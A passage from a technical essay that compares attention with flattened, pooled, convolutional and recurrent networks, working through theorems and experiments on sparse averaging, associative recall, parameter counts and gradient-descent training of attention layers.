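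At the named position, the terms with C disappear and the difference is x. Elsewhere, both expressions in brackets are zero or negative, so both units output 0. For example, with C = 1 and x = 0.4, the difference is 0.4 − 0 at the named position and 0 − 0 at any other. The output layer sums the differences over all positions, which leaves only the named vector. The network has one hidden layer of 2Nd units.

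Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* and use it in a token-wise feedforward layer to read entries from a table. They note that the gate, unlike a softmax, is exact with finite weights. The wide feedforward network is therefore more accurate than the narrow attention unit on bounded data.

One unit per number is enough if the output layer corrects for a constant. The unit

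$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2Ce-C)$$

outputs x + C at the named position and 0 elsewhere, so subtracting C from the sum gives the correct answer. This takes exactly Nd units, and the worst-case bound for q = 1 shows that Nd − 1 are too few. The same units also handle larger q. The selector then has q ones, and the output layer divides the sum by q before subtracting C.

The bound C must be chosen in advance. *Neural network realization of binary refinement iterates via a two-chart atlas selector* (2026), which uses the two-unit gate to switch between parts of a larger construction, includes a formula for values beyond the bound. At a blocked position, a value above C adds its excess over C to the output, so with C = 1 a value of 1.3 adds 0.3. Gaussian data have no upper bound, but a large enough C keeps the error small. For N = 200, d = 5 and C = 5, the total expected squared error from all 199 blocked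 tokens is about 0.00004, compared with 5 for always outputting zero.

If the pointer arrives as a position number t, an extra layer has to convert it into a one-hot vector. Entry i is

$$e_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(t-i+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-i-1),$$

which equals 1 for t = i and 0 for every other whole number. N units are enough for all the entries, since neighbouring ones share their terms. The layer must also pass on the data, which takes one unit per number, so its width is N(d + 1).

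The original sparse averaging task has N queries instead of one. The simplest solution gives each query its own set of gates, which takes N²d units in one layer. Alternatively, the network can process the queries one after another, carrying the data, the pointers and the finished answers from layer to layer. For fixed q, the width then stays of order Nd, but the depth grows in proportion to N. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues does not favor either design, because it only concerns the first layer.

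General results on minimum width give the same figure. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found that the minimum width at which ReLU networks of unlimited depth can approximate every function with a finite average size, measured by average error, is the larger of the number of inputs plus one and the number of outputs. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, showed that for bounded inputs the minimum is the largest of the number of inputs, the number of outputs and 2. For one query with q = 1 and the pointer given as a number, the minimum for bounded inputs is Nd + 1.

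They use the argument above to show that fewer units than inputs cannot suffice. A narrower network has the form g(Mx), where M maps some direction to zero, so it fails even on a function as simple as the squared length of x. Their construction for the upper bound compresses the whole input into a single number, then decodes it into the approximate answer. Like the cube construction for transformers, it shows that a network exists but does not show that a practical one does, since the depth can be enormous and the single number needs many digits. It also shows how little the lower bound restricts the later layers. Once the network has processed each number separately, it can pass all of them through one unit if precision is unlimited.

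Since Kim and colleagues' result covers every target function of this kind, no such task requires a deep ReLU network to be much wider than the size of its input and output, at least when one measures the average error. For fixed d and q, the gap in width on this task is therefore only log N versus N. Wang and colleagues call this gap exponential, which is correct in that N is exponential in log N. But the flattened network needs only about one unit per input number, so it is not exponentially large compared with its input.

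### Counting parameters

The number of weights makes a larger difference in practice. In an ordinary dense layer, every unit has a weight for every input. Nd units reading Nd data numbers therefore need N²d² weights, so doubling the sequence length quadruples the number of weights. The gating network, however, uses only three of each unit's parameters: the weight on one data number, the weight on one pointer entry and a constant.

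For one query with q = 1, N = 2,048 and d = 64, an attention unit can identify the positions by their 11 binary digits. Each token then consists of 64 data numbers, 11 digits for its own position and 11 digits for the pointer, or 86 numbers in all. The query and key matrices are each 86 by 11 and the value matrix is 86 by 64, but the construction only has to copy 11 entries with each of the first two and 64 with the third.

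| | All parameters of a dense version | Parameters the construction uses |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the flattened network | 17.4 billion | 393,216 |
| Attention unit | 7,396 | 86 |

The flattened network receives its pointer in one-hot form here. If it received the 11 digits instead, it would need another 2,048 units, with 12 parameters each, to convert them, which would hardly change the comparison.

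The theorems guarantee only the gap in the right-hand column. A matrix of rank r has at least r nonzero entries, so for q = 1 every successful flattened network has at least Nd nonzero weights in its first layer, or 131,072 in this example. The gating network has three times that many parameters. A designer who knew in advance which weights the task needs could leave out the rest, but someone who trains a standard dense network has to store and update all 17.4 billion.

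The 393,216 parameters take only three different values. Every unit has a weight of 1 on its data number, a weight of 2C on its pointer entry and a constant of −C. The flattened network stores a separate copy of these three values for each of the 64 coordinates at each of the 2,048 positions.

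## What shared weights and input-dependent mixing each contribute

A transformer needs only one copy of such values, because it applies the same weights at every position. It also lets the pointers determine how it combines tokens, which the first layer of a flattened network cannot do. A network can have one of these features without the other. A convolution, for example, shares its weights but mixes tokens in a fixed way. Since a flattened network has neither feature, we can't tell from the lower bound on its width which one matters.

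### The cost of a whole layer

The earlier example, with q = 1, N = 2,048, d = 64 and positions written as 11 binary digits, shows what attention saves in total. For one query, attention computes 2,048 scores with 11 multiplications each, then takes a weighted average of 2,048 vectors of 64 numbers. The flattened network uses one gate for each data number, and each gate requires about one multiplication. If all 2,048 tokens have queries and each query gets its own gates, the work of both networks grows by a factor of 2,048.

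| | One query | 2,048 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for scores and averages | 153,600 | 315 million |
| Gates in the flattened network | 131,072 | 268 million |
| Parameters the attention unit uses | 86 | 86 |
| Parameters the gates use | 393,216 | 805 million |

Attention clearly saves parameters and width per token, but it doesn't save arithmetic or activations compared with a flattened network designed for the task. The arithmetic of both networks grows as N²d. Attention does need far less arithmetic than a dense flattened network, whose first layer needs 17.4 billion multiplications for a single query. With 86 numbers per token, the attention layer holds 176,128 numbers, more than the flattened network's minimum of 131,072, and it also computes a table of 4.2 million scores.

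The look-ups can be done without computing N² scores. An ordinary computer program could look up the 2,048 named vectors one by one and copy them. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network of fixed convolutions and elementwise multiplications can solve a similar look-up task in time almost proportional to N, but its number of layers grows as a power of log N. By computing all N² scores, attention can do all the look-ups at once in a constant number of layers.

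### With one query, shared weights are enough

If there is only one query and every token holds a copy of the query's pointer, shared weights and a fixed sum can solve the task without attention. This result comes from a derivation of a few lines, not a published theorem.

Token i holds its data, the binary digits b₁, b₂, … of its own position, and the digits p₁, p₂, … of the pointer. A token-wise network, with the same weights for every token, first counts the digits that differ:

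$$h=\sum_k \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b_k-p_k)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_k-b_k)\big].$$

At the named position h is 0, and everywhere else it is at least 1. The next layer can then reuse the flattened network's gate for data between −C and C, with 1 − h in place of the pointer entry e:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+C-2Ch),$$

which is 0 wherever h is at least 1. As before, adding up the results over all tokens and subtracting C gives the named vector.

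For N = 2,048 and d = 64, the first hidden layer has 22 units that make the comparison and 64 that carry the data, and the second has 64 gates. A dense version has 13,050 parameters, a tiny fraction of what a dense flattened network needs. Doubling the sequence length adds two units to the first layer. For q named positions, the token-wise network makes q comparisons, so its width is about d + 2q log₂ N.

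If only one token holds the pointer, an extra step, which also uses fixed mixing, can deliver it to the others. Every token receives the sum over all tokens, which equals the pointer because the other tokens hold zeros in the pointer's coordinates.

The lower bound for flattened networks still holds. This solution, written as a flattened network, has 86 first-layer units for each of 2,048 tokens, more than Nd in total. Weight sharing changes how many of those units need their own parameters.

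Wang and colleagues' separation concerns which networks exist for this one-query task, so it is evidence for weight sharing but not for input-dependent mixing. An experiment that compares only a transformer with a flattened network on this task also can't show that input-dependent mixing helps.

### With many queries, one summary is too small

The trick works because one pointer is short enough to send to every token. With N different queries, the tokens would need N pointers.

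Consider a network in which each token contributes a vector of m numbers, a fixed sum combines these vectors, and every token computes its output from the total and its own contents. A second derivation shows that m must grow with N. Let every data number be a plus or minus sign, scaled so that the vectors have length 1. The contributions of the other N − 1 tokens do not depend on token i's pointer. If two different data sequences in those tokens gave the same sum, token i would produce the same output for both, whichever position it named. But the two sequences differ at some position j, so the output would be wrong for one of them when the pointer names j. The sum must therefore distinguish all the data sequences, and with p bits per number this means

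$$mp\ge (N-1)d .$$

In the example this is 131,008 bits, or 8,188 numbers of 16 bits each. The argument also applies to convolutions and any other fixed weights if there is only one mixing step, because token i's sum still does not depend on its pointer.

With one query, a preliminary step that distributed the pointer solved this problem. More steps of the same kind do little for N queries, which follows from the reduction to set disjointness. Alice holds the first half of the sequence, whose Nd/2 signs record which numbers are in her set. Bob holds the second half, whose tokens name the positions in the first half. To simulate one step of pooling, each sends the other a subtotal of mp bits. After L steps Bob can read Alice's signs from his tokens' outputs and check whether the sets overlap. Disjointness requires Nd/2 bits, so

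$$2Lmp\ge \frac{Nd}{2}.$$

With two steps, the example still needs at least 1,024 numbers of 16 bits.

Attention avoids this bound because it computes a separate sum for each token, with weights that depend on that token's query, so no single vector has to contain all the data. A convolution also computes a separate sum for each token, but with fixed weights. The bound for several steps does not apply to convolutions because Alice and Bob would have to exchange subtotals for every token. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' construction, in which fixed convolutions succeed by using many layers.

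A recurrent network also shares its weights, but it reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each one. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 bits of memory for sparse averaging, even with q = 1, one number per token and any permitted error below 1. Alice's tokens again contain the data and Bob's contain the pointers. Alice runs the network on her half and sends the memory to Bob, who continues the run on his half. The memory therefore needs at least as many bits as disjointness requires. The bound holds even if the update is an arbitrary function of the memory and the current token. If the network reads the sequence a fixed number of times, the memory must still grow in proportion to N.

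This theorem does not show that attention needs less total memory. A transformer that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which come to 153,600 numbers in the example. The corresponding bound for a recurrent network, with 64 signs per token, is only about 65,000 bits. But the transformer's memory grows with the sequence without any new parameters, whereas the designer of a recurrent network has to fix its memory size in advance.

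The order of the input also matters. If the query comes first, a recurrent network can remember the pointer and ignore everything else, as in the one-query solution. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, cite earlier work in which recurrent language models made up most of their recall deficit when the query preceded the text. Boesch and Wee tested whether networks that read in both directions get the same benefit, and found no measurable advantage across ten training runs.

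### One output can still need many comparisons

Pooling is not always enough, even when the output is a single number. Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, studied such functions on sets of N elements, where order does not matter. They compared two architectures with shared weights. A sum-pooled network applies L functions to each element, sums each function's values over the set, and feeds the L totals to another network. A pairwise network does the same with functions of two elements, summing over all pairs.

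For sets of vectors with d coordinates, they construct a function that a pairwise network can approximate to any accuracy with L = 1, using component networks of a size polynomial in N, d and the inverse of the error. A sum-pooled network has a squared error of at least 1/12 of the function's mean square unless L exceeds roughly

$$N^{-2}\,e^{c\min(d,\sqrt N)}$$

for some constant c. This holds however large the other parts of the network are.

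The proof is easiest to follow for d = 1. Zweig and Bruna use the power sums p₁, p₂, and so on, where p_t adds up the t-th powers of the elements. Their target adds up the squares of the first N/2 power sums. They write the coefficients of all products p_s p_t in a table, which for the target has equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network with L totals can only produce a table of rank L or less, so it misses at least N/2 − L of the N/2 diagonal entries. Its relative squared error is therefore at least

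$$1-\frac{2L}{N}.$$

With N = 200 and L = 50, for example, it misses half the function. The argument resembles the one for flattened networks, where each first-layer unit covers one direction of the data. The gap is only linear for d = 1, since N totals are enough to represent any analytic symmetric function, but it becomes exponential when the vectors have more coordinates.

The exponential bound is informative only for large sets. If c were 1, it would rule out only L ≤ 2 for N = 100, but it would require more than 10³⁵ totals for N = 10,000 and d of at least 100. The theorem also requires complex inputs and analytic activation functions, which exclude ReLU. The pairwise network may apply any function to a pair, whereas attention can only multiply a value by a weight computed from an inner product. The result is good evidence that comparing pairs can be necessary, but it doesn't show that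 attention is the right way to compare them.

### Associative recall

Separating the two features in trained networks requires keeping weight sharing and changing only the mixing. Arora and colleagues did this on a task called multi-query associative recall. The input lists key-value pairs, such as A 4 B 3 C 6, and then repeats some of the keys. At each repeated key, the network must output the value that followed it earlier. The task is close to sparse averaging with q = 1, except that a token identifies its target by content instead of position.

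The experiments used two-layer networks trained on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. The networks had the same overall design, including token-wise layers, and differed only in how they mixed tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with a dimension of 64. The alternatives included several gated convolutions, which mix tokens with a fixed filter and multiply the result by a function of the token itself. The gated convolutions reached accuracy above 0.9 only when their dimension was at least as large as the sequence length.

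Arora and colleagues then made the convolution's filter depend on the input, with a peak at the distance between two matching keys. When they found these distances with a hard-coded comparison of the tokens, the necessary dimension hardly grew with sequence length. Finding them with autocorrelation worked less well, but still better than fixed filters. Weight sharing was the same throughout, so the improvement came from input-dependent mixing.

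The same pattern appeared in language models with about 360 million parameters. The table shows their perplexity on the second word of rare word pairs that had already appeared in the same text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the best possible score is 1.

| Model | Perplexity on repeated pairs |
|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 1.98 |
| Gated convolution | 5.98 |
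| Same, with attention at random tokens in three layers | 6.17 |
| Same, with attention only at tokens that had occurred before | 2.35 |

The last two rows compare models that used the same amount of computation. Adding attention helped only when the input determined where the model applied it.

### What later measurements changed

The claim that other architectures need a dimension as large as the sequence length has not held up in general. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs and finds that recurrent models succeed only within a narrow range of learning rates, which the earlier search could have missed. With better tuning, the recurrent model Mamba solved the task at lengths far above its hidden dimension. Hyena, a gated convolution, still performed worse than attention at small widths.

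This weakens the case against recurrent models more than the case for input-dependent mixing, because Mamba also computes its updates from the input. It is also consistent with the memory bound, because Mamba's memory is a table with many more entries than its hidden dimension. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) prove that reliable recall requires the size of this table to grow in proportion to the number of stored pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and that this growth is sufficient.

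In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how the number of key-value pairs a network can recall depends on the size of its memory. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the network can add all keys and values into one memory of fixed size S instead of storing them separately. With a vocabulary of 8,192, the simplest version recalled about S/32 pairs, so 1,024 memory entries were enough for roughly 32 pairs. When they varied the width from 32 to 512 and the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while keeping S fixed, most networks still recalled about the same number of pairs. Softmax attention solved every setting they tested.

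Each value in that task was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so at 32 memory entries per pair the network stored less than 0.4 bits of answers per entry. Trained networks thus need far more memory than the theorem's (N − 1)/2 bits, but the growth is linear, as the theorem predicts. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also finds that gated linear attention needs a larger memory as the number of pairs grows, while softmax attention has a mean accuracy of at least 0.999 in every setting.

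A large fixed memory can still hold a lot. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer, of the size used in their 340-million-parameter language models, on 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, and the best version recalled 3,442. Ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce this ability. For contexts of moderate length, a recurrent model's failure at recall may be due more to its training than to a lack of memory.

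Fixed mixing also contributes more than comparisons of whole architectures suggest. In a preliminary study on synthetic tasks, Boesch and Wee compared small recurrent networks with 1,024 memory entries. A fixed convolution over four neighbouring tokens, which adds no memory, raised accuracy on 32 pairs from 0.52 to 0.98 in one family of networks and from 0.15 to 0.59 in another. Tuning the learning rates reduced the gain to 0.13 in the first family but hardly changed it in the second.

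This is probably because a value always follows its key, so a fixed filter can join the two before the network stores them. A single attention layer has the same difficulty. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer did no better than random guessing on this task, but solved it once they added a simple convolution. Fixed mixing handles relations that are the same in every sequence, such as "the next token", but input-dependent mixing is needed for relations that change with the input, such as "the earlier token with this key".

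### Weights written by the input

Another way to describe input-dependent mixing is to treat attention as a feedforward network that does not store its own weights. Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, work this out for one attention head. For the current token x and the matrix X of all tokens so far, the output is

$$\sigma\big(x\,W_1(X)\big)\,W_2(X),\qquad W_1(X)=QK^{\top}X^{\top},\quad W_2(X)=XV,$$

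where σ is the softmax. This is a two-layer network whose hidden units are the attention scores. It has one hidden unit per token in the context, so in the example its hidden width is 2,048. The width that a flattened network needs has therefore not disappeared. The attention head generates it from the input with three small matrices, and pays for it in arithmetic.

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, compared this design with the usual one for approximating a function of two inputs, x, a list of *a* numbers, and I, a list of *b* numbers. In the usual design, the main network receives x together with an encoding of I. In the other design, the hypernetwork turns I into the weights of the main network, which receives only x.

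For arbitrary functions with bounded slopes and a permitted error ε, they show that the main network needs the following numbers of parameters, up to constant factors:

- in a hypernetwork, ε^{−a} are enough;
- in the usual design with an encoding of fixed length, at least ε^{−(a+b)} are necessary;
- in the usual design with an encoding of any length, at least ε^{−min(a+b, 2a)} are necessary.

With a = b = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 100 parameters, compared with 10,000 for either version of the usual design. The comparison leaves out the network that processes I, which may be very large. Galanti and Wolf also bound the total number of parameters, but only for targets where a few smooth features of I determine all the weights. The total is then of order ε^{−a} + ε^{−b}, or about 200 in the example, while the usual design still needs 10,000 for arbitrary functions. The lower bounds rely on technical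 assumptions, including a unique best approximation, and none of the theorems shows that gradient descent finds these networks.

Galanti and Wolf point out that the usual design is itself a hypernetwork in which I determines only the biases of the first layer. The pointer in a flattened network likewise determines only those biases. One of their synthetic targets is the inner product of x with a function of I, which has the same form as an attention score. On that target, the hypernetwork had lower error once the network that processed I had at least three layers.

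Their exponential gap does not carry over to sparse averaging, however. It concerns arbitrary functions, while sparse averaging only requires the network to multiply data by weights that depend on the pointers, and multiplication is cheap. A ReLU network cannot multiply two real numbers exactly, because its output is piecewise linear, but it can use the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big]$$

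and approximate the squares. With one hidden layer, k straight pieces approximate the square of a number between 0 and 1 to within 1/(4k²), so about 50 units are enough for an error of 0.0001. A deeper network can do this with fewer units. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and takes only two ReLU units. Each repeated application doubles the number of pieces, and s applications reduce the error to 4^{−(s+1)}. Six are enough for an error of about 0.00006.

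A ReLU network can compute a product exactly when one factor is 0 or 1, as in the gates above. The network becomes large because it needs so many products. With N queries there are N² pairs of tokens to compare, and a flattened network that gives every pair its own gates also needs separate parameters for each pair. In attention, input-dependent mixing gives each query its own weights, and weight sharing means the same few parameters produce those weights for all the pairs, so the parameter count doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

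If attention is a feedforward network with generated weights, the softmax might not be essential. Lu and Yang tested this by replacing it with a ReLU and a normalization step. With the usual position encodings and a short convolution, the ReLU version averaged 80.5 on a set of synthetic tasks, compared with 80.2 for softmax attention. They then added learned mixing along the hidden layer, so that a hidden unit could combine several tokens rather than correspond to one. In a comparison of eight language models with 1.3 billion parameters, one of the resulting models, HyperGLU, had an average rank of 1.9 over 16 benchmark scores, compared with 4.2 for softmax attention.

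Their method gives up some weight sharing to achieve this, because the new mixing step has separate parameters for each distance from the current token. For a context of 4,096 tokens, this adds about 270,000 parameters per head. They shrank the query and key matrices to keep the total parameter count the same as in ordinary attention. They did not test the method on very large models, and it cannot use the fastest existing attention software.

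Attention computes new mixing weights for every sequence but always applies the same value matrix V. Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Matrix Zonotopic Attention*, let the input adjust V as well. They tested this on synthetic targets that apply a different linear transformation to each input set. When the transformation could vary in 32 independent directions, one layer of their method explained 91 per cent of the variance in the target, compared with 40 per cent for four layers of ordinary attention. On a standard test of recognizing objects from point clouds, ordinary attention with the same number of parameters was slightly more accurate, at 79.9 per cent compared with 78.1.

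## Whether gradient descent finds the narrow solution

Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, takes a one-layer transformer to a solution equivalent to the one Sanford and colleagues constructed by hand. In their task, sparse token selection, the input specifies which positions are relevant. Other researchers have studied tasks in which nothing specifies the relevant token, so the network has to learn to recognize it by its content.

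### Training that reduces to two numbers

In Wang and colleagues' model, each of the N tokens holds a Gaussian data vector of d numbers and a position code of r numbers. A separate query token holds the query for the q named positions, already computed with the matrix inverse described earlier. One trainable matrix W replaces the product of the query and key matrices, and a value matrix V turns the weighted average of the tokens into d outputs.

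With d = 5 and r = 170, the sizes in their experiment, W and V have 31,500 entries in total. Wang and colleagues prove that training effectively changes only two numbers:

- the sharpness α, because W is always α times the identity matrix on the position codes;
- the value scale β, because V is always β times the identity matrix on the data.

All other entries stay at zero. The sharpness plays the same role as the multiplier α in the handmade construction.

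This happens because the data and the codes are symmetric. Rotating all the data vectors does not change their distribution, so the gradient cannot depend on direction in the data space, and V can only become a multiple of the identity. Reversing the sign of all the data reverses both the correct answer and the output, so the gradients of entries that link data to positions cancel on average. Because the codes consist of random signs, reversing one coordinate in every code leaves their distribution unchanged. It would also reverse the sign of the off-diagonal entries of W in that row and column, so those entries must stay at zero. Swapping two coordinates also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the diagonal entries of W must all be equal.

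The argument about codes requires the designer to keep drawing new codes, since a single fixed set lacks the symmetry it relies on. Wang and colleagues therefore define their model's output as an average over random codes. They also prove a version for one-hot codes, which are symmetric without any randomness. In that version, W also subtracts a constant from every score, but this doesn't change the softmax's output.

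For one-hot codes, one can write out the expected squared error. If each named token receives the weight s, the error is

$$d\left[q\Big(\beta s-\frac1q\Big)^2+\beta^2\,\frac{(1-qs)^2}{N-q}\right],\qquad s=\frac{1}{q+(N-q)e^{-\alpha}} .$$

The first term is the error in the named tokens' share, and the second is the noise from all the other tokens. The table gives the values for N = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, using the best value scale for each sharpness.

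| Sharpness α | Total weight on the three named tokens | Best value scale β | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 4.49 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 45.4% | 2.16 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 86.0% | 1.16 | 0.0007 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 1.02 | 0.00001 |

At the start β is zero, so the output is zero whatever the attention weights are, and α has no gradient. But β has a gradient, because the plain average of the 200 tokens includes the three named ones and so is slightly correlated with the right answer. β soon grows to nearly 1, and α then begins to rise. At α = 4, the error is only about 2 per cent of its initial value, even though more than half of the weight is still on the wrong tokens. This is because the data of the 197 wrong tokens mostly cancel out in the average, and a larger β makes up for the weight that the named tokens lack.

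The main difficulty in Wang and colleagues' proof is showing that β always stays small enough for α to keep rising. If β became too large, the output would overcount the named tokens, and gradient descent would reduce the sharpness to correct this.

The sharpness never stops growing, because a softmax cannot give the wrong tokens a weight of exactly zero. Near the end of training, the error and its slope with respect to α both shrink like e^{−2α}, so α grows like half the logarithm of the number of steps, and the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. In the experiment, one divided by the loss rose linearly, as predicted.

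### How many steps, and how wide

The main theorem uses freshly drawn codes and a width of order d + q log N. Up to logarithmic factors, gradient descent with learning rate η reaches a loss of ε after a number of steps of order

$$\frac{N^{(2-2\delta)/(1-3\delta)}}{\eta}+\frac{N^2d}{\eta\,\epsilon},$$

where δ, which must be below 0.1, limits how much the codes overlap. The learning rate can be at most r²/(40d²N), so at the highest permitted rate the second term grows like N³. This is a polynomial in N, so training does not take exponentially long. As a forecast, however, the bound is very loose. With the hidden factors set to 1, the second term gives about 140 million steps for the sizes in the experiment and ε = 0.01, whereas Wang and colleagues report convergence after about 10,000.

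The trained transformer in that experiment had 175 numbers per token, while a flattened network needs 1,000 first-layer units to solve the same task exactly. Wang and colleagues let W also attend to the query token, which the proof excludes, and the weight matrices still turned towards the predicted directions. In a smaller model that started from random weights, the two predicted blocks became multiples of the identity and everything else shrank to zero.

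However, the codes in the experiment did not meet the theorem's condition. Among 200 random codes of length 170, the two most similar typically have an inner product of about 0.3. Keeping every pairwise inner product below 0.1 takes roughly 1,600 coordinates, eight times the length of a one-hot code. By the same estimate, random codes with so little overlap are shorter than one-hot codes only when the sequence has more than about 2,600 tokens. Training succeeded anyway, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary, but the theorem doesn't explain the narrow model's success at this sequence length.

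### Longer sequences

The learned solution does not depend on any particular set of codes, because it only compares the query with each code and copies the data of the tokens that match. It should therefore work on sequences longer than those in training, as long as the codes have enough coordinates to keep the additional positions apart. Wang and colleagues prove this for fresh codes. If the loss at length N₁ is at most ε, then at a greater length N₂ it is at most of order

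$$\frac{N_2^2}{N_1^2}\,\epsilon .$$

The bound grows with the square of the sequence length because the weight that leaks to unnamed tokens grows roughly in proportion to their number. Going from 200 to 400 tokens quadruples the bound, which a little more training offsets. The result also holds for numbers of named positions that did not occur in training.

To test this, they trained on 200 tokens and measured the error at lengths of 250, 300, 350 and 400. At all four lengths, the error fell towards zero with fresh codes in every step but levelled off above zero with one fixed set. This is probably because a model that always receives the same 200 codes can adapt W to the accidental overlaps among them, which does not help with codes it has never received. After training, the random drawing is no longer necessary, and the model works with any fixed set of nearly orthogonal codes.

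### What the proof leaves out

Each simplification in the model makes training easier. The population loss assumes unlimited data, which the experiment approximated by using 256 new sequences at every step, or about 2.5 million over 10,000 steps. How many examples a finite training set would need is a separate question.

The proof also depends on merging the query and key matrices. If Q and K were separate and both started at zero, gradient descent would never change either one, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. A real attention layer keeps them separate, so it has to start from random weights, which break the symmetry the proof relies on.

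Putting the finished query in the input is another shortcut. Computing the query is a modest task when q is constant, as the main theorem assumes, but the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would learn to do it.

Wang and colleagues did not train a feedforward network for comparison. Their separation is between a narrow transformer that gradient descent can train and flattened networks too narrow to represent the task at all. Their results don't settle whether gradient descent would find the gates in a wide enough flattened network. They also don't consider the pooled network from the previous section.

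Zhang, Zhao and colleagues relaxed one of these restrictions in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) by making the model learn an unknown value matrix instead of the identity. They proved that the excess loss after t steps is of order 1/t, with matching upper and lower bounds. When they trained all the weights of a similar layer, only the block that compares positions and the block that reads the data changed noticeably, which supports the simplification in both proofs.

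In their version of token selection, however, the relevant positions are the same in every sequence, and the model has to discover them. The target is then a linear function of the whole input, which a flattened network can compute with only d units. Their position codes also have N coordinates each. The result shows that attention weights can converge to a fixed pattern at a known rate, but it does not cover tasks where attention has an advantage in width.

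### When only the content marks the token

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the network has to find the relevant token without a pointer. Every token is Gaussian noise, but one, at a random position, is also shifted along a hidden direction k\*. The output is that token's component along another hidden direction, v\*. In a text, for instance, k\* might distinguish the one word that expresses a judgement, and v\* might distinguish praise from criticism. The network has to learn both directions from examples.

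A linear function of the flattened sequence does badly because it must give each position a fixed weight. With ten equally likely positions and the noise level from Marion and colleagues' experiments, the best linear function leaves 95 per cent of the output's variance unexplained. As the sequence gets longer, the best linear function becomes no better than always predicting zero.

A softmax suits this task unusually well. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, consider a version in which all tokens have the same amount of noise. Let χᵢ be the component of token i along k\*. It is Gaussian with mean √ν for the relevant token and mean 0 for the others, where ν is the strength of the signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token i is the relevant one is

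$$\frac{e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_j}} .$$

These probabilities are a softmax. The best possible prediction is the average of the tokens' components along v\*, weighted by these probabilities, and one attention head can compute it. With a different kind of noise, the probabilities would generally have a different form, and the head's weights would not match them exactly.

Duranthon and colleagues compare softmax attention with linear attention, in which the weight of token i is 1 + χᵢ. As the signal strength ν grows, the error falls like 1/ν for linear attention and exponentially for softmax attention. In a variant where the relevant token is the one with the largest component along k\*, a sharp softmax can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, while linear attention leaves 66 per cent of the variance unexplained with 10 tokens and 93 per cent with 100.

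### Weak signals and the right baseline

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) asked how weak a signal a classifier can detect. A fixed share of the sequences, such as half, are positive, meaning a few tokens at random positions contain a hidden vector of length θ in addition to noise. The classifier has to distinguish these from the remaining sequences, which are pure noise.

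A linear classifier can average all the tokens and look for the hidden vector in the result. With one marked token, averaging leaves a signal of θ/N and noise of about 1/√N, so the error vanishes only if θ is much larger than √N. Giving each position its own weights does not change this requirement if the signal does not favour certain positions. An attention head can instead put nearly all its weight on the token with the largest component along the hidden vector. The largest of N standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 log N), so for long sequences a signal slightly stronger than this is enough. Barnfield and colleagues summarize the requirement as logarithmic in N, but their theorem requires only the square root of log N.

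For N = 10,000, the two scales are 100 and 4.3. Suppose θ = 8, half of the sequences are positive, and each positive sequence has one marked token. The best averaging classifier is wrong 48 per cent of the time. An attention head that selects the largest component and compares it with 5.5 misses 0.6 per cent of the positive sequences and wrongly flags about 0.02 per cent of the negative ones.

But this does not require attention. For example, a steep gate with weights shared across positions can apply the same threshold to each token separately, outputting 1 if the component exceeds 5.5 and 0 otherwise. A fixed sum over all tokens then counts how many passed. This count is at least 1 exactly when the largest component exceeds 5.5, so the two classifiers make the same decision on every sequence.

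This seems to contradict another result of Barnfield and colleagues, who prove that replacing the softmax with a gate on each token brings back the √N requirement. Their theorem covers gates that are a fixed function of the component multiplied by some factor. Such a gate cannot raise its threshold as the sequence gets longer, so too many noise tokens pass. Adding one trainable number to the gate removes this obstacle. The number has to grow with N, but so does the final threshold in their attention classifier.

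The same objection applies to single-location regression, and it doesn't depend on thresholds. If there is only one query and it is the same for every sequence, the output of softmax attention is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\chi_i}z_i}{\sum_i e^{\chi_i}},$$

where χᵢ is the score of token i and zᵢ its value. Every term in the two sums depends on one token only. A network that applies the same function to each token, adds up the results and divides one total by the other therefore computes exactly the same thing. No result on tasks of this kind can separate attention from pooling with shared weights. What the theorems do establish is a gap between networks that can suppress irrelevant tokens and linear methods that cannot.

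Marion and colleagues prove convergence for a predictor that is itself a pooled network. To simplify the analysis, they replace the softmax with erf, a smooth step function that gates each token separately based on its score, and add up the gated values. With 10 tokens of 10,000 numbers each and their scaling of the scores, the gate is about 0.99 at the relevant token. The noise from the other nine has a variance of about 0.007, compared with 0.5 for the output.

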